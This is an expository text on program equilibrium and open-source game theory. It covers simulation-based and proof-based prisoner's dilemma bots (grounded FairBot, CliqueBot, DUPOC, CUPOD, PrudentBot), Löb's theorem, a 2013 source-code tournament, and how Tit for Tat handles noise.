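The program first looks for the earliest number on the list that is below ε. The amount of numbers before it tells the program how many earlier rounds to simulate. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.80, 0.02. Three numbers come before 0.02, so the program simulates three rounds and then makes its real move as if in round four:

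| Round | List that the programs receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, … |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.02, … |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.80, 0.02, … |
| 4 (the real move) | 0.62, 0.31, 0.80, 0.02, … |

In each simulated round, the program runs every player's program, including its own, on the shortened list. These programs simulate the rounds before theirs in the same way. Because they all stop at 0.02, the simulations can't go on forever, however many there are. The program then has a full history of all the players' moves and can apply any strategy to it, including grim trigger. Nothing in a shortened list shows that it has been shortened, so a program can't behave differently in a simulation. Similarly, a player in a repeated game doesn't know which round will be the last.

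Simulating everyone's program in every earlier round repeats the same simulations many times. When ε is small, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs finish with probability 1. But each round has only one distinct simulation per player. If the computer stores and reuses each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

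The method works best when all the players' programs receive the same list. They then all work from the same round and the same history, so the single game matches a repeated game with δ = 1 − ε. Cooper and colleagues call these programs correlated εGroundedπBots and prove that every player's average payoff is ε times their total in the repeated game. This holds even if one player submits a different kind of program, as long as all the programs finish.

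This leads to a folk theorem, a result that describes which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. For any set of average payoffs that meets two conditions, there is an equilibrium of correlated programs that achieves it if ε is small enough. First, the players must be able to produce the payoffs by some combination of actions, which they may coordinate using a shared random signal. Second, each player must get more than the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

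In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get 1 point by defecting, so both players must get more than 1. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, and so does an arrangement where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, which gives them 1.8 and 3.8 points respectively. Large temptation payoffs no longer prevent cooperation. If T is 100, the program version of grim trigger still sustains cooperation when ε is at most 2/99.

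The players have to agree on more than they would with grounded FairBot. They need a shared source of random numbers, and Filan notes that there are many public ones and no obvious choice. They also need to use the same ε. If they don't, the programs still finish, but the payoffs may not match those of a repeated game. The programs must discourage private random numbers, which could make a player's simulated move differ from the real one. Cooper and colleagues have each simulation report when a program uses private numbers, so that the others can punish it.

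### When each player has a separate list

Without a shared list, each program uses its own random numbers for all its simulations, so its simulated history is consistent but may differ completely from another program's. One program may defect to punish someone while another, whose simulations contained no defection, keeps cooperating.

This does no harm if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action. The three-player game above is like this, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all such games. In their solution, player 1 punishes whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected. If player 2 defects with probability q, player 2 gains 5q on average. Each of the other two players detects the defection and takes away 3 points with probability at least (1 − ε)q, so player 2 loses at least 6(1 − ε)q on average.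 Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. The two punishments don't have to happen at the same time, because the losses they cause add up.

Cooperation can fail when a punishment works only if two players carry it out together. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third one does, but if only one hires a lawyer, that doesn't stop a defector. If pirate 1 defects, the others can't punish him by defecting too, because he gets 14 regardless of how many of them defect.

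Pirate 1 can exploit this by using a random number that comes later in the list than the one that ends the simulations. Pirate 1's program defects if that number is below 3/4. The number stays the same throughout another pirate's simulations, so the program defects in every round or in none, and simulating more rounds doesn't make it more likely to be caught. Each of the other two pirates detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so the chance that both hire a lawyer is at most 9/16. Pirate 1 then averages at least 10.65 gold pieces, whichever punishment the others use, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the pirates shared a list, the other two would detect the same defections and could hire lawyers together.

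In some games, a program can do better by simulating its opponent more than once. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then has $6 and can keep it all or return $4. If player 2 keeps the money with probability q and player 1 simulates this once, player 2 averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars, which for small q is more than the $2 it would get by always returning $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 twice and sends the money only if both simulations return it, player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than $2. Player 1's program can safely run two simulations because player 2 submits a program that returns the money without simulating player 1.

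But Cooper and colleagues prove that the pirates cannot fully cooperate without shared random numbers if their programs use each other's code only by running it. The proof assumes a condition that excludes programs that punish others by not finishing. It is based on how many levels of simulation each program runs, which depends on the program's random numbers. A program can detect a defection only if it runs more levels than the program that defects.

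Let t be the largest number such that pirate 1's program runs at least t levels with probability 3/4 or more, and suppose the program defects whenever it runs at least t levels. Pirate 1 gains 4 gold pieces if the defection goes unpunished and loses 1 if the others punish it, so the others have to detect it often. Even if pirate 3 always detects it, pirate 2's program must run at least t + 1 levels with probability 3/4 or more. But pirate 2 could then defect in those cases, and deterring this would require pirate 1's program to run at least t + 2 levels with probability 3/4 or more, which contradicts the choice of t. Programs that compare texts, such as CliqueBot, avoid the problem because they detect a changed program every time.

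## Can a program retaliate when there is no next round?

In a repeated game, retaliation always comes after the defection it punishes, so it cannot deter a defection in a round that both players know is the last. A single game consists only of a last round, so retaliation looks impossible there.

A program can retaliate in a one-shot game because it reads the opponent's code before it acts. Suppose Alice has submitted CliqueBot and Bob is deciding what to submit. CliqueBot punishes any defection in the same move, so Bob would get 1 point by submitting DefectBot and 3 by submitting CliqueBot. He can compare these scores before the game starts, and the comparison deters him from defecting.

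Axelrod thought that retaliation should be quick, and no repeated-game strategy can respond as quickly as a program that reads its opponent's code. But he also valued retaliation because it discourages a player who has defected from doing so again, which a program in a single game can't do. Retaliation can deter Bob only if he expects it before he submits his program. If he submits DefectBot without thinking about what Alice might submit, both get 1 point and the game is over.

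### A folk theorem for programs

CliqueBot is the simplest case of a general result that Tennenholtz proved for games with any number of players. The result uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff that the others can hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma, this payoff is 1.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers any combination of actions, random or not, that gives every player at least their minimax payoff. For each such combination, there is a program equilibrium in which the players take those actions. They all submit the same text, which lists everyone's agreed action. For each player, it also lists the actions that the others would use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. The program knows which player it is acting for and works as follows:

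1. It compares the other players' programs with its own text, one at a time.
2. If it finds a program that differs, it carries out its part of the punishment for that player and stops.
3. If all the texts match, it takes its own player's agreed action.

If everyone submits this program, everyone takes the agreed action. If one player submits anything else, the other programs detect it and punish that player. The player then gets at most the minimax payoff, so nobody can gain by switching.

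Comparing texts also solves the problem of working out who defected first, which simulation ran into in the three-player game where player 1 can take 3 points from either of the others. The comparison immediately shows whose program differs from the agreed one. If it is player 2's, player 1 takes 3 points from player 2, and player 3 defects. Player 2 then gets 8 − 3 = 5 points by defecting or 3 − 3 = 0 by cooperating, both less than the 6 points from the agreed program.

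The folk theorem for simulation-based programs required a small enough ε and payoffs above the minimax level. Tennenholtz's theorem has no ε and also allows payoffs equal to the minimax level. However, his players randomise independently, so the theorem doesn't cover arrangements that need a shared random signal, such as tossing a coin to decide who gets the better deal.

### Punishing a harmless difference

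Cooper and colleagues note that Tennenholtz's proof relies on comparing texts. This makes the punishment certain but indiscriminate, since it also falls on programs whose authors weren't trying to exploit each other. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on how it runs, or if one author writes in C++ and the other in Python.

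The damage grows with the number of versions in use. Suppose n versions of CliqueBot are equally common and programs are paired at random. A program meets its own version with probability 1/n, so it averages 1 + 2/n points. With two versions the average is 2 points, and with ten it is 1.2, barely better than if everyone submitted DefectBot. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare such a population to a war between incompatible cliques in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Authors could give their programs a list of acceptable texts, but then people would have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation.

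To deter Bob from defecting, Alice's program only has to punish programs that defect. To do that, it needs a way to find out what Bob's program will do, no matter how he wrote it.

### Cooperating only on proof

Grounded FairBot runs its opponent's code to find out what the opponent will do. A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove facts about programs because numbers can encode a program's text and every step it takes.

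This suggests the following program:

*Search every text of up to k characters for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program. If there is one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

Vladimir Slepnev proposed the idea in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published it under the name FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The number k is its proof budget, which is finite, so the search always ends.

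Some opponents are easy for DUPOC. CooperateBot's only instruction is to cooperate, so there is a short proof that it does. Unless k is tiny, DUPOC finds this proof and cooperates. DefectBot never cooperates, so no correct proof can show that it does, and DUPOC defects.

DUPOC is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. Assuming only that the proof system is sound, so that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate in that case. This holds for any opponent and whatever DUPOC's budget is.

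No program can earn the temptation payoff, T, against DUPOC, so the highest possible score against it is 3. This holds even if T is 100, whereas grounded FairBot stops deterring defection once T reaches 6. Two DUPOCs are therefore a program equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

### Two programs waiting for each other

It isn't obvious that two DUPOCs will cooperate with each other. Alice's will cooperate only if it finds a proof that Bob's will, and Bob's will cooperate only if it finds a proof that Alice's will. Neither has an instruction to go first. A proof about Bob's program would seem to need to contain a proof about Alice's, which would need to contain another proof about Bob's, and so on. No finite proof could contain all of these, so both searches should fail.

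If k is large enough, both programs find a proof and cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 percent wrongly predicted that the programs would defect.

The mistake is to assume that a proof about Bob's program has to retrace its search. A proof can instead use a general fact about the code: if a short enough proof exists, the search will find it. Alice and Bob may have written their programs differently, but the following is true of both. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then there is a proof about each one separately. Each program finds the proof about the other and cooperates. In short:

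*If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both programs cooperate.*

Peano arithmetic can prove this statement from the two programs' code alone. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can also prove p, a result known as **Löb's theorem**.

This is surprising because "if p has a proof, then p is true" seems safe to say about any p. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers. Suppose it is false. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, which is false. A sound system therefore can't prove this kind of statement for every p. It can prove it for the two DUPOCs' cooperation because the programs are designed to cooperate when a proof of cooperation exists.

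The proof of Löb's theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Howard's MIRROR program used quotation to check its own text without containing a full copy of it, and logicians use a similar trick to construct this sentence, usually written Ψ:

*If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate.*

The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof is a mechanical task, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Putting the two together gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
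2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then they do cooperate, because of how their code works.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly the sentence Ψ, so Ψ now has a proof.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 implies that both programs cooperate.

Peano arithmetic can express every step, so together they form the finite proof that the two programs are looking for.

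### How long is the proof?

Barasz and colleagues mostly let their programs search proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. For a program with a budget, the proof has to fit within k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case and published it in a journal in 2019. Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with budget k. Suppose that the system can prove, for every k,

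□ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system can prove p(k) for every k above k̂. If p(k) is the statement that two DUPOCs with budget k cooperate, the first line follows from their code, so they cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

A threshold exists because the proof grows much more slowly than the budget, so the proof fits once the budget is large enough. Most of the argument is the same for every budget k. The part that changes is the number k itself, which takes few digits to write compared with its size. In binary, a million takes 20 digits and a trillion takes 40, so increasing the budget from a million characters to a trillion adds only about 20 characters to the proof each time k appears.

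Nobody has worked out exactly where this threshold lies. Levine lists this as an open problem, and says that solving it for a particular proof system would involve first confirming a technical condition that Critch's theorem needs. It is more certain that a threshold exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) fully specifies a proof system and writes out the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The check confirmed that two DUPOCs cooperate for all large enough budgets.

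The search would take far too long if a program tried every text in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the argument works for any order of search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. A program that can deal with unfamiliar opponents would have to search more widely, guided by rules of thumb like those in existing proof software. Critch and colleagues conjecture that such a program could run on an ordinary computer, but they did not build one.

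### Meeting programs of other kinds

Programmers who write DUPOC need to agree on much less than programmers who write CliqueBot. Critch proves that cooperation extends to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, as long as their budgets are large enough and allow for longer opponents. The programs can have different budgets and be written in different languages. Barasz and colleagues show that they don't even need the same axioms, as long as both sets of axioms prove everything that some common system proves and that system is strong enough for the argument.

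DUPOC also cooperates with grounded FairBot, which doesn't look for proofs at all. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves this in a few lines, ignoring DUPOC's budget for simplicity:

1. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates. This follows from DUPOC's code.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying what it simulates.
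3. So if there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. DUPOC finds it and cooperates, and so does grounded FairBot.

Since grounded FairBot copies whatever DUPOC does, DUPOC is effectively playing against itself. Oesterheld also includes two relatives of DUPOC. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and the other, PrudentBot, also checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. Any pairing of these four programs results in mutual cooperation and is a program equilibrium if ε is small enough and PrudentBot's check allows for grounded FairBot's occasional cooperation with DefectBot. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four.

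The table shows how likely each program in the top row is to cooperate with various opponents when ε = 0.05 and DUPOC's budget is large enough.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | Grounded FairBot | DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program with an added comment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grounded FairBot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A program that cooperates 90 percent of the time | 0 | 0.905 | 0 |
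| DefectBot | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the row for the program that cooperates 90 percent of the time, grounded FairBot retaliates in proportion to the small chance of defection. DUPOC retaliates as harshly as it would against certain defection, because there is no proof that the opponent cooperates.

Critch and colleagues describe a less strict version that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. With large enough budgets, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. If q is 0.95, both figures are about 0.90.

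### Are a program's threats credible?

A threat in a repeated game is credible only if the player who made it would want to carry it out. Grim trigger's threat is credible because, once someone has defected, both players expect defection forever. With δ = 0.9, the punishing player expects 10 points from defecting and only 9 from cooperating once more and defecting from then on.

Tit for Tat's threat is less credible. Suppose two players use it and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting, and the retaliating player scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Ignoring the defection restores mutual cooperation and is worth 3/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, these totals are 26.3 and 30. Ignoring the defection is better whenever δ is above 2/3, but Tit for Tat deters a single defection only if δ is at least 2/3. So above that level, a player who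 expects the other to keep using Tit for Tat would rather not carry out the threat that deters defection.

A program doesn't face this choice, since its author has already decided how it will respond. The author would have no reason to regret the punishment anyway, because defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. But the author might want to take back the cooperation. If Alice knew that Bob's DUPOC was about to cooperate, she could gain 2 points by making her own program defect at the last moment. The code therefore matters more for making the promise to cooperate credible than for making the threat to punish credible.

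In other games, a threat may be credible only if a program commits to carrying it out. Suppose a shop sets its prices while a rival decides whether to open next door. If the rival stays away, the shop gets 5 and the rival gets 1, whatever the prices. If the rival opens, each gets 3 at normal prices and 0 in a price war. A shopkeeper who saw the rival open would not want to start a price war, but a program can be written to start one anyway. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore gives an equilibrium in which the shop charges normal prices and the rival stays away.

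All of this assumes that the opponent read the same program that runs. Critch argues that a program cannot get around this by changing its answer at the last moment. Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Alice's program has already found a proof that Bob's will cooperate, so it will cooperate too. Bob's program could apparently earn 5 points by printing "defect" instead of "cooperate", without changing her program's move. But if Bob's program were going to print "defect", that would follow from its code, and Alice's program would not have found the proof.

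This answer doesn't cover Bob himself, who might replace the program after Alice's has read it. Duclaux and colleagues describe this kind of freedom as having undetectable deviations, meaning that for any program a player might submit, another looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither picks a program at random, the only program equilibrium outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, because if a pair of programs cooperated, either player could swap in a lookalike that defects, and the other program would still cooperate.

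Critch and colleagues reply that players in one-off games can only be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium if they have some way of learning what the others will do. Players who can learn this could often use the same openness to show that they have committed to cooperating. This argument is reasonable for games where players have to coordinate. It is less convincing for the prisoner's dilemma, because players can reach mutual defection without knowing anything about each other. It also doesn't show that a commitment will last, since players can learn what someone intends without knowing whether that person could change their mind.

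Their example has the same gap. Two institutions adopt a policy of cooperating with anyone they know will cooperate, and each inspects the other's rules, culture and staff. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement gives each institution the evidence its policy requires, although it is not a contract and cannot be enforced. The prediction comes true for much the same reason two DUPOCs cooperate, provided neither institution can secretly change its policy between inspection and decision.

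## Should a program cooperate by default?

Axelrod's definition of niceness, never being the first to defect, doesn't fit two programs that each move once at the same time. For them, niceness could mean any of these:

- The program cooperates unless it finds evidence that its opponent will defect.
- The program cooperates with any opponent that will cooperate back.
- The program never exploits an opponent that cooperates unconditionally.

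Tit for Tat does all three in a repeated game, but a program in a single game can do all three and still fail to cooperate with a copy of itself.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues define a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

*Search every text of up to k characters for a proof that the opponent defects against this program. If there is one, defect; otherwise cooperate.*

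CUPOD is DUPOC with the two moves swapped. With a budget of 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

CUPOD defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits an opponent that cooperates, as long as the proof system is sound. It is therefore nice by all three definitions. However, a program whose defection is too hard to prove within the budget can exploit CUPOD.

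Two CUPODs look certain to cooperate, since each gives the other the benefit of the doubt. But the argument that makes two DUPOCs cooperate also works with the moves swapped:

1. If there is a short enough proof that both programs defect, each program finds a proof that the other defects, and so both defect.
2. Peano arithmetic can prove step 1 from the programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that both programs defect. If k is large enough, both programs find it and defect.

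Two CUPODs (programs that cooperate unless they find proof of defection) with tiny proof-search budgets score 3 points each, because they find no proof and cooperate. Above some budget threshold, both defect and score 1 each, so being able to reason more makes them worse off. A program's default matters less here than what it tries to prove, because with large enough budgets, two programs that look for proof of cooperation end up cooperating, while two that look for proof of defection end up defecting.

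Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions might similarly cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may come to expect defection and therefore defect. Critch and colleagues advise such institutions to adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent. This advice only applies to institutions that would defect whenever they confidently predicted defection, and the theorem doesn't show how common those are.

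Another of their programs, DIMCID, shows how a defensive check can backfire. It defects if it can prove the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". Critch and colleagues concluded that DIMCID and CooperateBot, which always cooperates, would both cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to refute this. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves the statement DIMCID is checking. Finding such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, and Löb's theorem shows that, with a large enough budget, it does defect against CooperateBot.

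### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD and that CUPOD would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. The programs look like mirror images, but swapping the moves in their code doesn't swap them inside the proof checker they both use, which undermines an argument from symmetry.

Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by making the proof system itself symmetric. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom saying that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. The rest of the argument is short:

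1. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects against it.
2. Swapping the moves turns each program into the other, and so turns each of these statements into the other. Either both statements have a proof of at most k characters or neither does.
3. If both had one, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. This is impossible, because DUPOC is unexploitable.
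4. So neither search succeeds. DUPOC defects by default and CUPOD cooperates by default.

This holds for any budget, as long as both programs have the same one. Both search for proofs of true statements, but no proof is short enough to fit within the budget.

The table shows what each program scores when budgets are large.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CUPOD | Against DUPOC |
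|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPOD | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

DUPOC scores at least as well as CUPOD in every column, but it defects against CUPOD even though CUPOD cooperates with it.

Every program either exploits some opponents or can be exploited. Suppose an opponent has enough time to run a program's code, see what it will do, and do the opposite. The two moves always differ, so one player exploits the other. Against this opponent, DUPOC defects and scores 5, while CUPOD cooperates and scores 0. When a program can't work out what its opponent will do, its default determines whether its mistake is to exploit the opponent or to be exploited.

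Duclaux and colleagues claim their result only for their own proof system. If the system instead fixed cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, swapping the moves might make a proof invalid or change its length, and step 2 would fail. Soundness would still rule out the outcome in step 3, but the programs might both cooperate or both defect. Treating the moves symmetrically is a natural choice, since their names don't indicate the payoffs, but Critch and colleagues asked about a broad class of proof systems, and this argument doesn't settle the question for all of them.

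### How PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot

DUPOC scores 3 points against CooperateBot, although it could safely score 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and scores 5. DUPOC and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot can cooperate with DUPOC and with another PrudentBot, for the same reason that two DUPOCs cooperate. Like DUPOC, PrudentBot cannot be exploited.

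Proving that DUPOC defects against DefectBot takes more than Peano arithmetic, at least in the version where programs can search proofs of any length. PrudentBot has to show that DUPOC will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so the result depends on Peano arithmetic being consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom when checking how the opponent treats DefectBot. For programs with limited budgets, Duclaux and colleagues say the equivalent step is to allow a larger budget. Nobody knows whether a proof that a search of k characters fails can itself fit into about k characters.

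PrudentBot considers how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for modal agents, programs that decide what to do only by what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. Suppose a modal agent considers only how opponents treat it, and it provably cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC then provably cooperates back, just as CooperateBot does, so the agent can't distinguish the two and cooperates with both. To find out whether an opponent's cooperation is conditional, it has to check how the opponent treats another program.

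### Is it wise to exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues argue that people object to exploiting CooperateBot because they imagine it as a trusting person. They ask the reader to imagine having a cold and deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. This can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels they should spread it in return. They also quote Binmore, who thought rational players should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play.

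The example is a good answer to the moral objection. If a player cared about the virus as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. But the example doesn't show that exploiting CooperateBot is a good strategy when other programs can read the exploiter's code.

Another argument for PrudentBot is that programs that cooperate with CooperateBot help it survive, which gives defectors a program to exploit. In a population of DUPOCs and CooperateBots, everyone scores 3. A new DefectBot scores 5 against each CooperateBot and 1 against each DUPOC, so it does better than the residents if more than half of them are CooperateBots.

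But this danger seems to correct itself if higher-scoring programs become more common. DUPOC scores 1 point against a defector and CooperateBot scores 0, so CooperateBots become rarer relative to DUPOCs. Once DUPOCs outnumber CooperateBots, defectors score less than DUPOCs and start to decline.

PrudentBot also has drawbacks. It needs a second proof search, which helps only against programs like CooperateBot. It also does badly against "protectors", programs that cooperate only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot. A protector defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects in return, so each scores 1. DUPOC would score 3 against a protector. PrudentBot therefore scores 2 points more than DUPOC against each CooperateBot and 2 points less against each protector. If other opponents treat the two programs alike, PrudentBot does better only if CooperateBots outnumber protectors.

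Barasz and colleagues didn't expect programs that judge opponents in unusual ways to arise naturally. Their examples were TrollBot, which rewards cooperation with DefectBot, and JustBot, which cooperates with programs that cooperate with the proof-based FairBot. But a program that protects CooperateBot is no stranger than PrudentBot, which also judges opponents by how they treat a third program.

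Duclaux and colleagues included a protector, TitForTatBot, in a library of eight programs. TitForTatBot cooperates with exactly those programs in the library that cooperate with CooperateBot. They simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Every population they tried reached full cooperation, and in most of them DUPOC survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. PrudentBot was not in the library, so they didn't test whether it could have invaded.

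Tester and Tranquilizer also probed for weak opponents in Axelrod's second tournament. They had to defect against an opponent to find out whether it would retaliate, and they often lost its cooperation as a result. PrudentBot reads its opponent's code instead, so it can exploit CooperateBot without ever defecting against DUPOC. But other programs can read PrudentBot's code too, and could punish it for exploiting CooperateBot. Nobody could punish Tester this way in Axelrod's tournament, because no entry could see how its opponent treated other players.

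### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament for programs of this kind on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, with a prize of half a bitcoin. Each of the 21 entries was a function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Every program played each of the others once. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

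Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) gives the final scores. The top three programs ignored their opponent's code and chose their moves at random. A reader later reran the tournament 100 times to reduce the effect of chance, and posted the averages in the comments.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
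| rpglover64 | Chose at random, with equal chances | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, with equal chances | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Tried to copy its opponent, but defected in every original game | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three different people | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

The original ranking depended a lot on luck, since three programs that behaved identically got different scores. In the reruns, Quinn's program came first and Sy's came third.

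The random programs also benefited because many entries ran their opponent's code to see what it would do. A random program could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game, so its opponent sometimes cooperated with a defector. One commenter thought random programs would do terribly in a second tournament, because they are easy to detect and defect against.

Unconditional cooperation did badly, with the three CooperateBots finishing 16th, 17th and 18th out of 21 in the reruns. The programmer of one had expected other entrants to focus on securing mutual cooperation rather than exploiting weak programs. The eight nice entries in Axelrod's first tournament could cooperate with one another, but each CooperateBot had only two others like it among its 20 opponents and no way to punish the rest.

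Quinn's success is weak evidence for niceness, even though the program cooperated with CooperateBot. Another participant had announced a program that would cooperate only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, and Quinn hoped to trick such programs into cooperating. Quinn was annoyed to find that three CooperateBots had entered, since the program gave up points by cooperating with them. Against everyone else, Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. Quinn gained no points from this, but lowering a rival's score helps when only first place wins a prize.

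The entrant nshepperd misjudged the field in the same way. The first version of nshepperd's program resembled PrudentBot and cooperated only with programs that defected against DefectBot. nshepperd removed this condition, expecting other entrants to punish programs that exploited CooperateBot, but regretted it after seeing three CooperateBots in the results. The final program also crashed whenever it simulated certain opponents, so its low score of 25 is weak evidence about either version.

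The tournament is decent evidence against cooperating unconditionally when there are few reliable partners. It is much weaker evidence against cooperating with programs that will cooperate back, because so few entries recognised a willing partner. selbram had expected many more programs that copied their opponents, and therefore much more mutual cooperation.

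## How do repeated-game strategies recover from mistakes?

In Axelrod's tournaments, every program made the move it had chosen, and its opponent always saw that move correctly. Tit for Tat copes badly without these guarantees. Suppose Alice and Bob both play it, and Alice defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cooperates | Defects (mistake) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
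| Bob | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

The two players then take turns defecting for the rest of the game, with echoes like those in Tit for Tat's game against Joss, and both average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake can make both cooperate again, but it can just as easily leave both defecting every round.

To find the long-run average, suppose that every move has the same small chance of coming out wrong. Alice's move copies Bob's previous one, which copied Alice's move from the round before that. The game therefore contains two separate chains of copying, one through Alice's odd-numbered moves and Bob's even-numbered ones, and the other through the remaining moves. Each error flips all the later moves in its chain until another error flips them back. After many rounds, a chain is as likely to have had an odd number of errors as an even number,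 so each player cooperates half the time. The two moves in any round belong to different chains, so all four outcomes are equally likely. Each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both had tossed coins. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same result as (R + S + T + P)/4.

When two Tit for Tat players face each other, the error rate affects only how quickly cooperation falls towards 50 percent. If each move has probability e of being flipped, a player cooperates in round n with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ/2. This falls to 57 percent by round 100 with one error in every 100 moves, and by round 1,000 with one in every 1,000. This is why *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that even arbitrarily rare errors drastically reduce Tit for Tat's performance.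 *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) reports experiments in which errors also reduced people's cooperation when their partner strictly followed Tit for Tat.

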